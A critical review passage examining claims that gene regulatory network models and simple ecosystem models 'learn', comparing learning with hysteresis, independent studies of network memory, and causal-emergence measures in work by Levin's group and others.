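The clearest result in human cells comes from an experiment by Bonzanni, Rouleau, Levin and Kaplan, which Smart and colleagues summarize. The experimenters used light to stimulate HEK cells, a line derived from human embryonic kidney, and measured the voltage across the cell membrane. The response declined with repetition and recovered with rest, so it met both necessary conditions for habituation. It also showed signs of depending on the frequency of the stimulus. The experimenters traced part of the effect to the cells' own potassium channels, pores in the membrane. The result therefore demonstrates habituation in cells that aren't neurons, but not in a gene regulatory network.

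*Stentor coeruleus*, a large single-celled organism, contracts when touched and gradually stops responding to repeated touches. This habituation appears to depend on fast calcium channels and not on making new proteins. The habituated state can persist when the cell divides, so some cellular memories could plausibly survive cell division in a patient.

Smart and colleagues also cite an observation in non-neural cells of the massed–spaced effect, in which training spread out over time leaves a stronger memory than the same amount of training all at once. The observation shows that the timing of a stimulus can affect such cells, which is relevant to pulsed dosing, but the effect does not require them to associate two stimuli. For gene networks, Pla-Mauri and Solé have proposed circuits for habituation, sensitization and the massed–spaced effect that biologists could build from standard genetic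 parts.

For Pavlovian pairing, the two Tufts surveys and the study by Etcheverry and colleagues report only simulations and leave tests in cells to future work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Levin a grant of $3,922,051 for a project that was to include such tests and ran from April 2022 to March 2026. The project description, *Re-training molecular networks*, presents associative conditioning in gene networks as a hypothesis to test and makes the medical promise conditional on laboratory verification. It gives no experimental results.

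## Whether a trained network has learned

The argument that these models learn has two premises. The first, a definition, is that a system learns if past experience specifically changes its later behaviour, whatever the system is made of. The second is that trained models change in this way. If both hold, the models learn even though their wiring stays the same.

The evidence for the second premise is strong that the change lasts, but weaker that it is specific. Clamping a node and then releasing it often leaves a model in a new state, but without an unpaired control, the surveys don't establish that an association depends on the pairing. The definition of learning is more contentious than this premise because very simple devices satisfy it.

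### Learning and hysteresis

When a brief stimulus moves a system into another attractor, the system stays there after the stimulus ends, like a light switch after it is flipped. If that is enough for learning, then "learning" is just another name for hysteresis. Lissek (2025) gives the example of the fungus *Candida albicans*, in which a cell type persists across generations because the protein Wor1 remains present. Biologists call this memory, but it would be odd to say that the fungus had learned its cell type.

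Biswas and colleagues describe UCS-based memory as the simplest kind they tested and suggest that bioengineers could use it "as a simple latch". They compare pairing memory to an AND gate, an electronic component that responds only when both inputs are on. Both kinds can be described without terms from psychology. Nearly all the models with memory in their survey had the UCS-based kind, so counting only latches would hardly change the total.

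Associative memory is more reasonably called learning. In a plain latch the output stays on, but in the four-node circuit with the memory node M, R turns off again and only the effect of NS on R has changed. M is still a latch, so this is also hysteresis. Both terms can apply, because hysteresis explains how the circuit stores the event and "learning" describes how the stored event affects later responses. A learned connection can also consist of latches, like the "pseudo-synapses" in the model by Sorek and colleagues.

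Reviewers of both surveys raised a different objection. In the podcast episode *Conversation #2 between Chris Fields, Richard Watson, and Mike Levin*, Levin recalls that they asked where the memory could be if the network's structure had not changed. One reviewer called it impossible. Watson explained that training pushes the network into a different attractor, as the four-node circuit illustrates, and Levin accepted this. The explanation answers the reviewers, because anyone who measured M could see the difference. But it also confirms that the mechanism is the familiar one behind the latch objection.

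A more general dispute about learning in brains also bears on what the reviewers wanted. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, which does not discuss gene networks, argues that associative bonds do not explain Pavlovian learning and criticizes neuroscientists for searching brains for them. If its argument is right, the lack of any change in connections is no reason to deny that a network has learned. But it also stresses that associative bonds encode nothing, and a similar objection applies to a single latch, because M records that a pairing happened but not, for example, how long after the bell the food came.

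The Tufts group defends its vocabulary mainly on the grounds that it is useful. Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026) make this argument in full in *Training Ecosystems*, a study of simulated animal populations. They accept that dynamical systems theory can describe the same effects, but point out that chemistry can also describe a brain that learns. In their view, behavioural terms reveal structure that the dynamical description does not highlight, and suggest different experiments.

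The surveys support this up to a point, since a researcher looking only for extra attractors would have had little reason to test every trio of nodes for Pavlovian pairing. But an analogy can suggest good experiments without being an accurate description. When psychologists say a dog has learned an association, they can also predict the effects of further training. They expect extinction, for example, and blocking, in which a light added to a bell that already signals food gains little effect of its own. The surveys tested for neither. If associations in gene networks followed these rules, a researcher could make predictions by calling them "learning" that would not follow from calling them "hysteresis".

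For comparison, *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria* describes living *E. coli* that store a number as the ratio between two plasmids. Chemical inputs activate some of the cells, and a low dose of an antibiotic then lowers the ratio in those cells. The experimenters used this to train mixed cultures on tic-tac-toe. The distinction between state and wiring does not separate the bacteria from the circuit, because the stored number is part of the cells' state just as M is part of the circuit's. The bacteria differ in having a rule that gradually adjusts the stored number in response to a teaching signal.

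### Independent studies of network memory

Other groups have found the lasting effect in their own models. In *Irreversibility in Bacterial Regulatory Networks*, Zhao, Wytock and colleagues (2024) ran a test much like the one for UCS-based memory on a Boolean model of *E. coli*. They took an 87-gene core from a database of the bacterium's regulatory links and forced one gene on or off until the model settled. Then they restored the gene to its earlier value and let the model settle again. For 51 of the 87 genes, this temporary change could leave the model in a different attractor. The database does not give the exact logical rules, so the researchers sampled many sets of rules that fitted the links. How often a gene had this effect depended on the rules.

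Restoring the gene rules out a stuck input node as the cause of a lasting change, which the Tufts test does not do. Zhao and colleagues also worked out which genes could have a lasting effect. Such an effect requires a positive circuit, a loop with an even number of repressive links, because these loops make several stable states possible. Genes closer to a downstream positive circuit are more likely to cause an irreversible change. A weighted count of the paths from each gene to these circuits explained 55–62% of the variation between genes.

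The Tufts surveys did not make predictions of this sort. In the podcast, Fields suggested that a network's architecture might show which stimuli would produce a memory, and Levin replied that the group had simply tried every combination. Zhao and colleagues found promising places to intervene without using any behavioural terms. They describe the effect as irreversibility and relate it to hysteresis. Their work therefore weakens the argument from usefulness. They also raise the possibility of programming the state of bacterial cells without altering their genes.

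Zhao and colleagues have indirect evidence from living cells. They compared the model with data from bacteria that had lost the gene *crp* and then evolved for ten days. Among the genes whose activity changed most, the model correctly predicted the direction of change for 10 of 11 under one culture method and 33 of 42 under another. But the loss of *crp* was permanent, so this comparison does not test whether a brief change would have lasting effects. They name several genes that experimenters could use for a direct test.

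In *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli* (2025), Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues measure memory as a change in a system's state after a temporary stimulus. In their models, positive feedback sustains memory for a long time, especially when the feedback creates two stable states, while some kinds of negative feedback erase memory. Oscillating circuits can store a stimulus in the timing of their cycles, without positive feedback. The 2022 survey compared average levels, so it could have missed this type of memory.

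Sevlever and colleagues also applied their measure to mouse embryonic stem cells that had briefly received signals to specialize. Some genes partly returned to their earlier activity, while others showed signs of commitment to the new cell type. This is evidence of a lasting effect in living cells, but it does not particularly support calling that effect "learning", because the measure describes the cells' state, not their response to a later stimulus.

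Memory can also take the form of traces that recent inputs leave in a network's activity. In *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks*, Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo (2025) simulated a core of 70 *E. coli* genes connected in loops, with an output node that can use these traces. In one task, the output had to switch on when one signal arrived exactly six steps after another. This requires memory because the first signal has gone by the time the second arrives. The model works best when the effect of its starting state eventually fades, whereas a latch, such as a bistable switch, can hold its state indefinitely.

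Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo call these traces "soft memory" and use "training" to mean adjusting the links from the core to the output. They adjust these links with a statistical fit, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for a cell, and suggest that evolution could adjust them in nature. Their results support the idea that a fixed network can hold information about its past. Unlike the Tufts definition, though, their terminology separates holding that information from learning to use it.

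### Learning in ecosystem models

If the Tufts definition is right, learning should also appear far outside cells. Samanta and colleagues looked for it in a model of two animal populations, *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − (*x* + α*y*)/*K*)

Here *r* is the growth rate of *x*, *K* sets the level at which growth stops, and α determines how strongly *y* holds *x* back. A matching equation, with its own values of *r*, *K* and α, describes *y*. The researchers repeatedly added animals to population *x* and timed its return to within 5% of its previous level. They called steadily shorter recovery times habituation and steadily longer ones sensitization. They called a sudden, sustained change in recovery time at a particular addition "number learning", a primitive kind of counting.

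Of about 220,000 combinations of settings, 30.0% gave sensitization, 3.2% habituation and 3.1% number learning. In the examples tested with noise, habituation and sensitization persisted, but number learning disappeared at the lowest noise level, 0.5% of the starting population. Settings from three published models, two of lynx and hares and one of gut bacteria, produced none of these effects. In the paper's equations, each species limits the other, as competitors do, although the paper calls the model predator–prey. The negative results for lynx and hares are therefore weak evidence about real predators, which benefit from having more prey.

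Samanta and colleagues argue that their criterion is not empty, because about two thirds of the combinations showed no trend. They describe the possibility that many kinds of system learn as "a feature, not a bug". But to count as a trend, recovery time had to change by an average of only 0.01 time units per pulse, or 0.1 units (one simulation step) over ten pulses. They equate this total change with 10% of a recovery time of 10 units, but it is 1%.

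The size of the simulation step could also make a network appear to count. If the program records recovery times in steps of 0.1, a smooth drift will look like a flat stretch followed by a jump. For a recovery time of 3 units or less, one such jump exceeds the 3% needed for number learning. An artifact of this kind would fit the loss of number learning under slight noise, although noise could disrupt a real threshold just as easily.

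Recovery times can drift simply because the starting balance between the two populations is unstable, which happens when the two species' α values multiply to more than 1. Adding animals to one population can then start a slow decline in the other, which changes how the first responds to the next pulse. The product exceeds 1 for over half the pairs of α values in the ranges tested.

The labels also depend on what the researchers measure. They measured both recovery time and how far each pulse had shifted the level of *x* after recovery. Of the 35,140 combinations with a trend in both measures, 90.6% showed sensitization in recovery time and habituation in the size of the shift. In the example used to test stimulus strength, habituation appeared only when the pulse exceeded about 80% of the population, and it generally grew with larger pulses, the opposite of the typical pattern in animals.

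The ecosystem results are therefore better evidence that the criterion is easy to meet than that gene networks learn. They are also somewhat at odds with the group's suggestion that evolution has favoured memory in biological networks, because Samanta and colleagues attribute learning in their model to the mathematics alone. *Engineering Basal Cognition* similarly argues that cognition must be rare in single cells if it requires neural representations, but that a definition based on what cells do can include many more cases.

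### Causal emergence

The Tufts group has also looked for a sign of learning in a network's overall activity, not only in the response of one node. In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) analysed models of 29 biological networks before, during and after training. Causal emergence here measures how much a whole system predicts about the future beyond what its parts predict. The networks' scores rose with training, in five distinct patterns. These patterns correlated with biological categories but did not match the usual classifications of networks by structure and function.

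*Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach, illustrates the measure with a simulated flock of birds whose centre predicts its own movement better than the behaviour of individual birds does. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same definition to artificial neural networks. It explains that the score adds what only the whole predicts about the future of single parts to what only the whole predicts about its own future.

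A system of only two nodes can score above zero on causal emergence without having goals or learning. Suppose that nodes A and B switch on and off at random, except that they match at the next step if and only if they match now. Knowing A alone, or B alone, reveals nothing about the next step. Knowing both reveals whether they will match, which is one bit of information that neither node carries by itself, so the pair has causal emergence.

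Pigozzi and colleagues go further, writing that learning can "reify the existence of an agent emerging over its parts", and suggest that evolution favours this property. But a higher score shows only that the nodes' future depends more on their joint state. Training might cause this simply by moving the network into an attractor in which more nodes vary together. To establish agency, researchers would need other evidence, for example that the network reaches the same outcome by different routes when something blocks its usual one. The paper declares that Levin receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that hopes to use the learning abilities of molecular networks in medicine. The journal published an erratum to the paper in February 2026.

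The result may also depend on the measure. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* distinguishes three approaches to measuring causal emergence. Erik Hoel, a co-author of the 2021 survey, developed one that compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one to find which has the stronger causal effects. *Consilience in Causation* found this kind of emergence with every measure of causation it tested. That supports Hoel's approach but does not show that training a gene network would raise its score on his measure too.

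Studies of artificial systems disagree about whether learning generally raises such scores. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* reports that causal emergence tracks and predicts artificial agents' reward. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* found that emergence accompanied better predictions in evolved networks. However, *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence in Active Inference* (2026) studied agents that learned without rewards and found that a related score did not simply grow with training. The effect of learning was clear only in the score's separate components. A rise in the total score is therefore not a reliable sign of learning in every system.

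The September 2025 preprint *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* reports that stimuli which erased a memory did not remove the gain in causal emergence that training had produced. It also reports that networks with higher causal emergence tend to learn better, and it compares the relationship to a ratchet, in which integration increases with learning but does not fall with forgetting.

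A score that stays high after the memory has gone cannot measure whether that memory is present. The result also implies that the erasure was incomplete. In a model with fixed equations and no noise, a network returned exactly to its state before training would behave as it did then and have the same score. The erasing stimulus must therefore have removed the tested response but left the network in a different state. Animals also retain something after extinction, since they usually relearn a lost response faster than they first learned it. Retraining the erased networks and comparing them with untrained ones would show whether the remaining change also speeds up relearning.
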